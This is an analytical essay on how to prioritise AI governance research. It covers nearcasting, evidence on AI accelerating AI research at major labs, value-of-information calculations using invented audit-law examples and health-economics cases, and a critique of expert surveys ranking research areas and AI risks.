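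Karnofsky uses "nearcasting" to mean answering strategic questions on the assumption that the key events happen in a world otherwise much like today's. In Stein-Perlman's breakdown, the researcher describes that world, then asks what goals people should have in it, what the important actors could do, and which facts make those actions possible. Finally, the researcher asks how the real future will probably differ and whether that changes the conclusions.

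Suppose a company automates most of its AI research in 2027, under today's laws and with today's agencies. The company could choose not to use its newest model for research, and the Commerce Department could attach conditions to chip exports. Congress could order audits, but few trained auditors would be available to carry them out. But a serious accident might happen first and make Congress act much faster than usual, so a bill drafted in advance would be more useful than it seems given today's politics.

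Nearcasts go out of date if the key events come late, but Stein-Perlman gives good reasons to concentrate on the near future. It is easier to foresee, and later researchers can work on later decades. When Karnofsky proposed the method, its main assumption was mostly a simplification, but if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, that assumption is now close to a prediction.

### A worked case: is AI speeding up AI research?

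In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported a fairly reassuring finding of "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. At the end of November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported his remarks alongside figures from the October report. AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code. The share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

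The 88% figure doesn't show how much work people still do. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, a change counted as fully autonomous only if it took fewer than three rounds of human instructions. A change would have counted toward the 88% whether an engineer sent three short messages or rewrote half the code.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Huxiu cites Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole process can speed up. In an invented example, a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project now takes 60 + 4 = 64 days, so research runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast, because people would still spend 60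 days choosing experiments and waiting for training runs.

Google's two statements are therefore compatible, because AI could have helped with every part of the new models while the research got harder, leaving the overall pace about the same. The company also had reason to word the statements differently, since it had an incentive to show in a safety report that a dangerous threshold was still some way off and to impress people with its progress in an interview.

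Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. According to a summary by Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the period of comparison as March 2024 to October 2025.

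Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Speed-ups multiply, so 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range.

Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, probably by a lot. Google's finding doesn't contradict this, since the two companies may use AI differently.

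People disagree more about whether the speed-up will keep growing as better AI builds better AI. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop about automating AI research, Toner, Beers and colleagues write that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Huxiu expects three limits: training runs and data centres take months or years, each improvement needs more experiments than the last, and outside fields like mathematics there is often no automatic way to check whether an idea is good.

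Toby Ord, whose paper Clark also summarises, argues that the time needed to train each new generation of models can't shrink to nothing, so the speed-up must eventually stop growing. This is only mildly reassuring because, as Ord points out, if the speed-up levelled off once AI had made research ten times faster, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is good evidence about the next few months, but weaker evidence about much higher speeds, where training time would matter more.

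Four possible actions show what depends on the answer.

| Action | AI adds little speed | AI roughly doubles the speed | The speed-up keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress makes companies wait 60–90 days before using a new frontier model in AI research | Weak case, since the wait would hardly slow progress | Depends on what the wait costs | Strong case, and the wait may need to be longer |
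| Congress requires outside audits of frontier models | Audit before public release | Also audit before companies use a model heavily in their own research | Also repeat the audits during development |
| The Commerce Department requires location checks on exported chips | Decide on the costs and benefits today | Start earlier | Start at once, though better algorithms could soon make small smuggled stocks sufficient |
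| Congress requires companies to disclose how much AI speeds up their research | Worth doing | Worth doing | Worth doing |

The case for a waiting period depends heavily on the answer. The answer mainly affects when audits should happen. For chip checks, it affects the timetable and, in the extreme case, how long the rule would be useful. Disclosure is worth having in every column because, like the compute disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose, it would help to show which column is right.

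### Testing whether an answer matters

The table is an example of a general test for relevance, which is to vary the answer to a question over its plausible range and see whether any decision changes. If the best choice stays the same throughout the range, more research on the question won't help with that decision. If the best choice changes, finding the point where it changes is useful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a waiting period is worth 8 × (s − 1) units, where s is the speed-up from AI and 1 means no speed-up. If delaying AI's benefits loses 10 units, the wait is worthwhile only when s is above 2.25. That threshold is within the range of 1.2 to 2.4 implied by METR's figures, so a better measurement of s could change the decision. If the delay loses only 1 unit, the threshold is about 1.1, below the whole range, and Congress can act without knowing s more precisely.

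The result is reliable only if the range covers the plausible estimates. Researchers tend to draw the range around their own best guess, so it is safer to include the estimates of informed people who disagree with them. Varying only one uncertainty at a time is also a mistake, because it can miss combinations that change the decision. For example, an American pause might look unwise if alignment is hard but the US lead is small, and unnecessary if the lead is large but alignment is easy. It could still be right if alignment is hard and the lead is large, but a researcher who starts by assuming easy alignment and a small lead would not test that combination by changing one assumption at a time.

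Karnofsky's colleagues varied many assumptions together in a spreadsheet model of which country would lead in AI, how various measures would affect this, and how well things would then turn out. They looked for conclusions that held under many assumptions, and for assumptions important enough to investigate further. Karnofsky thought people would rightly mock anyone who relied on the model for a major decision, but a model can help researchers choose questions long before it is good enough to base policy on.

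The test can also start from a policy. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends that policymakers state which of their beliefs are assumptions and work out what harm a policy would do if an assumption proved false. Its example is a policy that succeeds only if AI performance keeps growing steadily. Before adopting such a policy, a government should ask what harm it would do if performance levelled off.

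### Acting without the answer

Some uncertainties matter a great deal but won't be resolved in time. A decision-maker can then choose an action that does well under most of the plausible answers, or make a plan that depends on what people observe later.

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy is mostly of the first kind. As Clark describes it, the United States would pay for AI safety research, tools for verifying international agreements, regulatory expertise, and emergency plans. Most of these would be useful whether the country later decided to race, cooperate or stop. Clark also quotes signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who asked for something similar, "the option to buy time".

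Such actions are robust, but they can do less good than an action designed for the situation that actually arises. Suppose a robust action is worth 3 whether alignment is hard or easy, while a worldwide halt is worth 10 if alignment is hard and −6 if it is easy (again with invented numbers). The halt has the higher expected value only if the chance that alignment is hard is above about 56%. Above that threshold, choosing the robust action gives up some expected benefit to avoid the worst result.

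Robustness also depends on whose goals count. RAND's strategy is meant to secure American geopolitical advantage as well as humanity's survival, so a Chinese official might not find it robust. Even protecting models from theft, which looked widely useful in Karnofsky's scenarios, could hide projects from rival countries, a drawback that Barnett and Scher raised.

A conditional plan sets out in advance what people will do if they observe something. Stein-Perlman calls a full set of these plans, with each set of observations matched to a plan, a playbook. The agenda on pacing AI development lists what a conditional plan has to settle. Somebody must choose the warning signs beforehand and watch for them, and somebody needs the authority to declare that the condition has been met. While the resulting restriction lasts, somebody has to check compliance and make sure the time is used to deal with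 the danger. There also has to be a way to tell whether the restriction has worked, has failed or is no longer needed.

Anthropic already has a condition of this kind in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to reach "dramatically accelerated progress", the company's capabilities must be improving, or it must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, not to more compute or other inputs. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its study, thinks it already has.

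They can disagree because METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. A trigger is least useful when nobody can measure precisely enough to tell whether it has been reached. Anthropic could reduce this problem by letting an outside body decide, or by acting once the upper part of the range passes the threshold. The second option would cause more false alarms, but a late response does more harm when progress is fast. If research is running at twice its old speed, a six-month argument about whether the threshold has been crossed lasts as long as it now takes to make what used to be a year of progress.

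## How to estimate what an answer is worth

Varying an answer over its plausible range shows whether it could change a decision, but not how much the change would be worth. Answering one question might have a 2% chance of preventing a small mistake, while answering another might have a 40% chance of preventing a large one. Both answers could change a decision, but they differ in their value of information, which is the expected gain from making the decision after learning the answer instead of now.

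Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out the mathematics for people who can gather more evidence before they decide. The calculation needs a list of possible actions, a list of possible states of the world, a probability for each state, and a number for how good each action would be in each state. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest that this number could measure patients cured instead of money.

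Let U(a, θ) be the value of taking action a when the world is in state θ, and let E stand for an average weighted by probability. Then:

Value of perfect information = E[ max over a of U(a, θ) ] − max over a of E[ U(a, θ) ]

In the first term, the decision-maker learns the true state and then picks the best action for it. In the second, they must pick one action without knowing the state. The difference is never negative, because they can ignore what they learn, and it is zero if the same action is best in every state.

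A real study produces a result, z, that is only a clue to the true state:

Value of imperfect information = E over z of [ max over a of E[ U(a, θ) given z ] ] − max over a of E[ U(a, θ) ]

For each result the study might produce, the researcher updates the probabilities, finds the best action and notes its expected value. The study is worth the average of these values minus the value of deciding now. Subtracting the cost of the study gives its net gain.

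The value of perfect information is a ceiling on what any study of a question could be worth. Ronald Howard calculates this ceiling for a company bidding for a contract, in a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). The company's own costs could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be from 0 to 2. Knowing its own costs would add 1/96 to the company's expected profit, while knowing the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain, but it determines whether the company can win the contract at a good price. The size of an uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to what resolving it is worth.

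Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values, so researchers can't always value questions one at a time. Research can also be worth paying for and still turn out badly. In a 1967 sequel, Howard calculated that if the company learned its own costs, its profit would stay the same 59% of the time and fall 22% of the time.

### How health researchers use the method

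According to *Value of Information* (Minelli and Baio, 2015), funders mostly set research priorities by consensus among experts and other interested parties, a process that tends to lack transparency and may give special interests too much influence. Some health economists instead calculate the value of proposed studies.

*Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (Woods, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) does this for HIV self-testing in Malawi. It estimates that a self-testing programme would avert about 1.88 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which represents a year of healthy life lost. The same money could avert 1.78 million DALYs elsewhere, so the net gain is about 108,000. This margin is so narrow that a modest error in either estimate could turn the gain into a loss.

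A one-year study could measure the programme's cost, and a three-year study could measure its outcomes, meaning the share of people it would get diagnosed. Each had a 33% chance of showing that the programme wasn't worthwhile.

| Study | DALYs averted if the answer came at once | If the programme runs during the study | If the programme waits for the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, 1 year | 89,000 | 66,000 | 67,000 |
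| Outcomes, 3 years | 42,000 | 12,000 | −20,000 |

The cost study was no more likely to change the decision, but it was worth about twice as much because it could prevent larger mistakes. Waiting for the outcomes study would do more harm than skipping it, because people would go three years without the tests.

These figures are upper limits, because they are calculated as if each study removed all the uncertainty about its question. They also depend heavily on what the money could achieve elsewhere. Woods and colleagues assumed that $500 spent on other HIV services would avert one DALY. When they instead used $138 per DALY, an estimate for Malawi's health spending in general, neither study was worth anything, because the programme was a bad use of money even under optimistic assumptions.

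Sometimes it is better to act on existing evidence than to gather more. In *How to estimate the health benefits of additional research*, Claxton, Griffin and colleagues (2015) compared these options for streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. They went back through the trials and estimated how many deaths a year each option could have prevented in the United Kingdom at the time.

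| After which trial | Chance that the drug reduced deaths | More research (upper limit) | Wider use of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| European 1 | 69% | 6,264 | 7,609 |
| NHLBI SMIT | 91% | 306 | 6,138 |
| European 3 | 98% | 27 | 7,125 |

Wider use was worth more at all three points, but the evidence did not reach statistical significance until the European 3 trial. Raiffa and Schlaifer had complained decades earlier that people treat the usual thresholds of .05 and .95 with "the same superstitious awe" as the number 13.

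Acting early can also make it harder to learn. After the British health service approved a group of Alzheimer's drugs in 2001, a large public trial of their long-term effects could not recruit enough patients. A law that required audits of every AI developer at once would create a similar problem, because researchers would have no unaudited developers to compare with.

The full method took about six weeks of a researcher's time per case in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004), which tested it for the British health service. That is reasonable before a clinical trial that will last years, but not before a two-month legal memo. For most questions in AI governance, an afternoon with a spreadsheet is more appropriate.

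### A worked example

Suppose Congress is considering a law that would require outside audits of frontier developers. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If auditors find dangers that developers miss, the law is worth +100. If the audits mainly create false confidence, it is worth −80. The law has a 60% chance of being beneficial, and doing nothing is worth 0.

Passing the law now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28. With perfect information, Congress would pass the law only if it was beneficial, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. Perfect information therefore adds 32.

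A more realistic study gets the right answer 80% of the time, whether the law is beneficial or harmful:

1. There is a 48% chance that the law is beneficial and the researchers correctly say so, and an 8% chance that it is harmful and they wrongly call it beneficial. Congress passes the law in both cases, which contributes 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 80 = 41.6.
2. There is a 32% chance that the law is harmful and the researchers correctly say so, and a 12% chance that it is beneficial and they wrongly call it harmful. Passing it after such a report would contribute 0.12 × 100 − 0.32 × 80 = −13.6, so Congress drops it and gets 0.
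3. Deciding after the study is worth 41.6, so the study adds 41.6 − 28 = 13.6.

The study is right 80% of the time but is worth less than half as much as perfect information. If it were right less than about 65% of the time, it would be worth nothing, even if it were better than a coin flip, because Congress should then pass the law whatever the researchers reported.

### Adding implementation

A law can pass and then achieve nothing. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the audit law takes effect as intended, and that otherwise it makes no difference, perhaps because the agency in charge never finds enough auditors. All the values halve: passing the law now is worth 14, perfect information adds 16 and the imperfect study adds 6.8. (If a failed law did harm, for example by letting companies advertise meaningless audits, the values would not simply halve.)

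Now suppose that research on implementation, such as drafting a better clause on auditors' access, would raise the chance of success to 70%.

| | 50% chance of success | 70% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Congress decides on present evidence | 14 | 19.6 |
| Congress decides with perfect information | 30 | 42 |

On their own, better implementation adds 5.6 and perfect information adds 16, but together they add 28, which is 6.4 more than the sum. Each makes the other more valuable, because knowing whether a law is good matters more if the law will work, and making it work matters more if Congress passes it only when it is good.

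Health economists use a similar table. According to the literature review *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, Fenwick and colleagues were the first to compare the value of further research with the value of getting people to use a treatment. They considered four situations, combining current or perfect information with current or perfect implementation.

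The best kind of research depends on how likely the law is to be beneficial. In the next table, the chance of success stays at 50%, except where better implementation raises it to 70%.

| Chance that the law is beneficial | Value of deciding now | Added by perfect information | Added by the 80% study | Added by better implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 (don't pass it) | 20 | 11.2 | 0 |
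| 50% | 5 | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| 60% | 14 | 16 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| 75% | 27.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 90% | 41 | 4 | 0 | 16.4 |

Research on whether the law is good is worth most when the decision is close, while research on how to implement it becomes more valuable as people grow more confident that it is good. If they are 40% confident, passing the law would have an expected value of −4, so Congress shouldn't pass it, and making it more likely to take effect adds no value.

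A different design could still make the law worth passing. Suppose a lawyer finds a way to cut the harm from 80 to 20, for example by banning developers from advertising an audit as proof of safety. Even with only a 40% chance of being beneficial, the law is now worth 0.5 × (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20) = 14, so Congress should pass it. At that 40% chance, the law is worth passing if the harm is below about 67. "Implementation research" can therefore be worth nothing if it only makes the law more likely to take effect, or a lot if it makes the law less harmful, even when the chance of benefit is the same.

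### Adding a question that affects several decisions

Suppose that knowing how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling would improve three other decisions: whether to require chip location checks, whether to cap training runs and whether to pause. If a definite answer adds 8 to the expected value of each decision, it is worth 24 in total, compared with 6.8 for the imperfect audit study. But the research may not produce a definite answer. If it is worth nothing when it fails, it is a better choice than the audit study only if its chance of success is above 6.8 ÷ 24, or about 28%.

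This kind of threshold is called a break-even point. It is often easier to use than an estimate, because a funder only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 28%. Someone who thinks it is 10% and someone who thinks it is 20% can agree to fund the audit study.

Adding the three gains assumes the decisions are separate. If Congress would cap training runs only after rejecting a pause, an answer can't improve both decisions in full, so the total is less than 24.

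An uncertainty can also be large without affecting any decision. *Cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis of NephroCheck and NGAL tests*, a study of tests for kidney injury, valued perfect information at about £66 million over ten years. But it valued resolving the uncertainty about patients' quality of life at £0, because the answer would not have changed which test to use. Similarly, answering a cross-cutting question could leave some of the decisions it seems to affect unchanged.

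Research on AI forecasting uses the term "value of information" differently. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled general forecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would substantially change the interviewees' views about AI risk. They then asked how much the answer to each question would change people's forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction. This is a good way to find cross-cutting questions, but a forecast can change a lot without changing any decision. To compare these questions with the audit study, a researcher would first need to identify the decisions each answer could change.

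### Uptake and deadlines

A finding has no effect on a decision if it arrives too late or nobody uses it, so researchers can multiply the value of an answer by the chance of finishing before the decision and by the chance that the decision-maker learns of the finding and acts on it (uptake). Measured rates of uptake are better than guesses where they exist, but the figures here are invented. The cross-cutting project has a 40% chance of settling its question, so it is worth 24 × 0.4 = 9.6 before these adjustments.

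| Project | Value before adjustments | Chance of finishing in time | Uptake | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting research on compute | 9.6 | 50% | 30% | 1.4 |
| Study of whether audits are beneficial | 6.8 | 70% | 50% | 2.4 |
| Better implementation of the audit law | 5.6 | 90% | 80% | 4.0 |

The ranking reverses because a congressional office can put a finished clause straight into a bill, whereas a report on compute trends has to reach and persuade several decision-makers.

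But this comparison may undervalue cross-cutting research, because an answer that comes too late for one decision can still inform the next. If Congress reconsiders chip controls every year, researchers need to finish in time for only one of several votes. The compute project would rank first if its chance of finishing in time multiplied by its uptake were above about 42%, compared with 15% in the table. For example, a 90% chance of finishing in time and 50% uptake would give 45%.

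Uptake also depends on what decision-makers value, so funders should use the decision-makers' values to predict decisions and their own values to judge outcomes. In the original example, where the audit law is certain to take effect, the legislators who control the vote might rate the harm from false confidence at 20 instead of 80. Even after a report that the law is harmful, passing it would then contribute 0.12 × 100 − 0.32 × 20 = 5.6 by their values, so they would pass it anyway. A funder who rates the harm at 80 might think the study was worth 13.6, but it would be worth nothing, however carefully the legislators read it, because it would not change their vote.

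Decision-makers may also wait for a study before acting, as in the Malawi example. Suppose the audit law's effects are spread evenly over five years. If Congress waits two years for the imperfect study, it gets only three-fifths of 41.6, or about 25, which is less than the 28 from passing the law immediately. Waiting is worthwhile only if the study takes less than about 20 months. If Congress can pass the law now and repeal it after a bad result, the two-year study adds about 8, provided that repeal is easy and the harm stops once the law is repealed.

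### Objections

The most obvious objection is that the probabilities are invented. Health economists can often base theirs on trials, but nobody has run a trial of AI audit laws. Multiplying several guesses together can also make the result look much more precise than it is.

Using ranges partly solves this problem. The 80% study could change the decision whenever the chance that the audit law is beneficial is between about 17% and 76%, so people who put that chance at 30% and 70% can agree that the study has some value. Where evidence is thin, Woods and colleagues likewise recommend finding the assumptions under which a study is worthwhile, then asking decision-makers whether those assumptions are plausible.

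Ranges can also show that a ranking is unreliable. In the table of adjusted values, implementation ranks above the audit study only if the law's chance of being beneficial is above about 56%. The example assumes 60%, and nobody could estimate that chance precisely enough to distinguish the two figures. A funder therefore shouldn't choose between the projects by comparing 4.0 with 2.4, and would do better to spend a few days collecting the existing evidence on audits first. Woods and colleagues similarly suggest a small initial grant when the decision to fund research depends on which plausible assumptions are used.

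Another objection is that the calculation leaves out options nobody has thought of. Raiffa and Schlaifer accept this, saying that decision-makers must first use intuition to choose the actions worth comparing. In the audit example, an analyst who compared only the original law with doing nothing would have missed the design that cut the harm to 20. Break-even points don't help much, because researchers can't calculate one for an option they haven't imagined. The method therefore tends to undervalue exploratory research. A funder can add a rough estimate of what new options might be worth, or judge exploratory projects separately.

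The calculation also leaves out benefits to the people involved, such as greater expertise and better relationships with officials. If Dafoe is right that written answers provide only about a fifth of the value of AI governance research, these omitted benefits are worth more than everything in the table. The implementation project leads the audit study by about 1.7. At Dafoe's ratio, the other benefits of two projects of this size would average about 13 each, so a difference of 1.7 in the audit study's favour would cancel the lead.

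A funder can still use the calculation by asking whether the audit study would plausibly bring 1.7 more in training and contacts.

Research can damage trust as well as build it. If researchers publicly embarrass an agency, its staff may refuse to talk to them about the next project. The formulas leave out this loss because they are based on the assumption that the worst thing a decision-maker can do with information is ignore it. Researchers therefore have to subtract the loss separately.

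## What surveys of experts say about research priorities

A value-of-information calculation needs numbers that nobody has measured, such as the chance that an audit law would do good. One way to estimate them is to survey many experts and average their answers. Several groups have used surveys like this to rank what the field should work on, but they mostly asked about goals, risks or technical topics, which are not quite the options a governance researcher chooses between.

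### How a survey produces a ranking

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ran the survey reported in *Expert Survey* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, to find out which technical research on AI reliability and security most deserved extra funding. They explain their method step by step.

The survey's organisers began with a list of 105 research areas in 20 categories, drawn from recent reviews, and revised it after consulting about 15 specialists. They deliberately left out policy and governance work. For each area, they found papers that illustrated it well and invited the first authors, then added other specialists. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated only areas within them.

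Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million more over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

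Multiplying the two can give a very different order from ranking by importance alone, as this example with invented scores shows:

| Question | Kind | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling? | Cross-cutting | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Do outside auditors find dangers that developers miss? | Desirability | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| What should the law let auditors see? | Implementation | 3 | 5 | 15 |

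The compute question ranks first by importance but last by the product. This scoring will usually favour implementation questions if they are usually easier to make progress on.

In the real survey, for example, "Access control and interface hardening", which is part of protecting AI models from attackers, tied for third on importance with an average of 4.75. Its tractability averaged only 2.75, so it came 44th for promise. The low tractability rating partly reflects the budget in the question. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments fund larger and longer programmes for areas like this one. A foundation with $10 million and a government with $1 billion therefore shouldn't use the same ranking.

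Multiplying an importance rating by a tractability rating doesn't give an expected value, because ratings of agreement don't measure amounts. Suppose solving problem A would be worth 100 and solving problem B 10, and a grant has a 10% chance of solving A or a 50% chance of solving B. The expected values are 10 and 5, so the money should go to A. But experts might strongly agree that solving either problem would significantly reduce severe harm, and give both a 5 for importance. If they gave A a 2 for tractability and B a 4, A would score 10 and B would score 20. The ranking also depends on how the scale is numbered. If O'Brien and colleagues had scored the same answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, access control would have come 48th.

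### What the surveys found

The experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey preferred practical work on tests and monitoring. The highest promise score, 21.25, went to forecasting what new abilities models will gain as developers scale them up. The next three areas were tests of whether models could help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22), tests for deception and similar behaviour (20.19), and monitoring of AI agents (19.70). Theoretical work on why deep learning succeeds ranked near the bottom. Outside auditors would rely on many of these tests, so the results are a reason to fund research that would make an audit law workable, though they don't show whether Congress should pass one.

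*Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes an agenda that Irregular, an AI security company, wrote with RAND and others, drawing on more than 20 experts. The agenda lists the ten most important priorities and, separately, the ten most cost-effective. The most cost-effective are basic shared tools that the field lacks, such as assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important usually require either action by governments or other large institutions, such as partnerships with AI companies, or deep technical research. One of these priorities is making it practical to use confidential computing, which protects data and models while a chip is processing them. Irregular says many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

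Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey also rated confidential computing as more important (4.57) than tractable (3.43). Separate lists of importance and tractability scores are more useful to a funder than a single list that multiplies them, because the funder can combine the two according to its own budget.

The largest of these surveys ranks risks rather than research priorities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 272 experts from 37 countries. Between September and November 2025, the experts considered 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion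 in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this once assuming no new measures against AI risks and once assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
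| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The drop from one column to the other may not reflect tractability. Saeri and colleagues warn that a larger drop may only mean that a risk had further to fall, and that the experts may have imagined different measures. They didn't ask which measures would work, what they would cost, or how tractable each risk was. So competition isn't necessarily an especially promising priority, although its risk falls by about 10 points and starts lower than the others.

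MIT's project website, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same number of experts but goes beyond the paper's data in saying that their answers point to enforced rules and, for some risks, international coordination. That may be right, but it is a judgement about which actions are desirable, and the experts didn't rate any particular rule.

Rethink Priorities asked about governance directly in an older survey, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. The think tank invited 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses. It asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. Respondents could also suggest other goals, estimate the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, and say when they expected transformative AI. They described their "theory of victory", their overall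 plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI and achieve lasting good outcomes.

A question about funding lets respondents weigh importance, tractability and possible harm in one answer, but nobody else can tell which of these decided the answer. The ratings are also harder to discuss in public than those of the other surveys, because MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), who published the survey, put the results in a shared folder and asked readers to follow a policy on passing them on. At first people had to request access, but since July 2023 anyone with the link has been able to read the results.

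| Survey | What respondents or experts prioritised | Kind of question it mainly informs |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Goals for AI governance | Desirability |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Technical research areas | Implementation |
| Irregular | Priorities for AI security, including policy and institutions | Implementation, with some desirability |
| Saeri and colleagues | Risks | Cross-cutting |

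No published survey appears to compare all three kinds of question on the same scale. Irregular's agenda comes closest, because it includes policy frameworks and institutions as well as engineering. The experts in *Towards best practices in AGI safety* rated what companies should do, and those in the Policy Delphi on European AI governance rated possible developments. So a funder can't use any of them to choose between a study of whether audits work and work on a better clause on auditors' access.

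### How reliable the rankings are

O'Brien and colleagues collected 546 assessments, about five per area. They left 29 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated them on at least one scale. Six of the top ten areas have only three or four ratings per scale. The top area's perfect 5 for importance is the average of three answers. One more expert answering "neutral" would have moved the area to joint fourth, and one answering "disagree" would have moved it to joint eighth.

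Other results are more reliable. Research on detecting hidden abilities in models came sixth, and the 16 people who rated it largely agreed. By contrast, the 12 people who rated research on building AI systems with provable safety guarantees gave it an average of 3.92 for importance, but they disagreed more than the raters of almost any other area. A funder who looked only at the average would miss this disagreement, which is worth investigating.

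The full table is also safer to use than the published list of the 15 "most promising" areas. O'Brien and colleagues say that every area on the list averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two averaged only 3.86 and 3.5 for tractability.

Saeri and colleagues had between 34 and 163 raters for each risk. Their five most severe risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means almost nothing. The estimates of catastrophe are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 8.9% to 18.1% for false information, the fifth risk. These intervals cover only variation among the experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

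The experts surveyed may not be representative, because people who answer such surveys differ from people who don't. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their invitations, which led to 163 completed surveys. This implies that roughly 100 of the 272 experts came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. People who worry about AI are presumably more likely to volunteer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

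The survey by O'Brien and colleagues has a different selection problem. They mainly invited people who had written papers on the areas in the survey, then asked them to rate areas they knew well. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a strong signal, but it is weak evidence because people who have chosen to work on a subject usually think that it matters and that more money would help. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how far respondents favoured their own work.

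How risks rank can depend on who answers. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the whole list, but 20th when only those with relevant expertise rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick risks outside their own field because those risks are prominent.

A larger sample can help show whether prominent people's views are widely shared. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, partly because they thought a few powerful voices dominated the public debate. But most AI researchers have no special knowledge of subjects like audit law or export controls, so for a narrow question it is better to ask 20 people who have studied it than 4,000 who haven't.

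Experts may also share assumptions. Rethink Priorities looked for people who knew about "longtermist" AI governance, which focuses on AI's effects on the very long-term future. Their ratings are informative for a funder with that focus, but much less so for one mainly concerned with biased algorithms. Shared assumptions also make agreement between surveys weaker evidence than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their result on tests for dangerous capabilities fits the 2023 survey of what AI companies should do, but the two surveys probably drew on overlapping communities.

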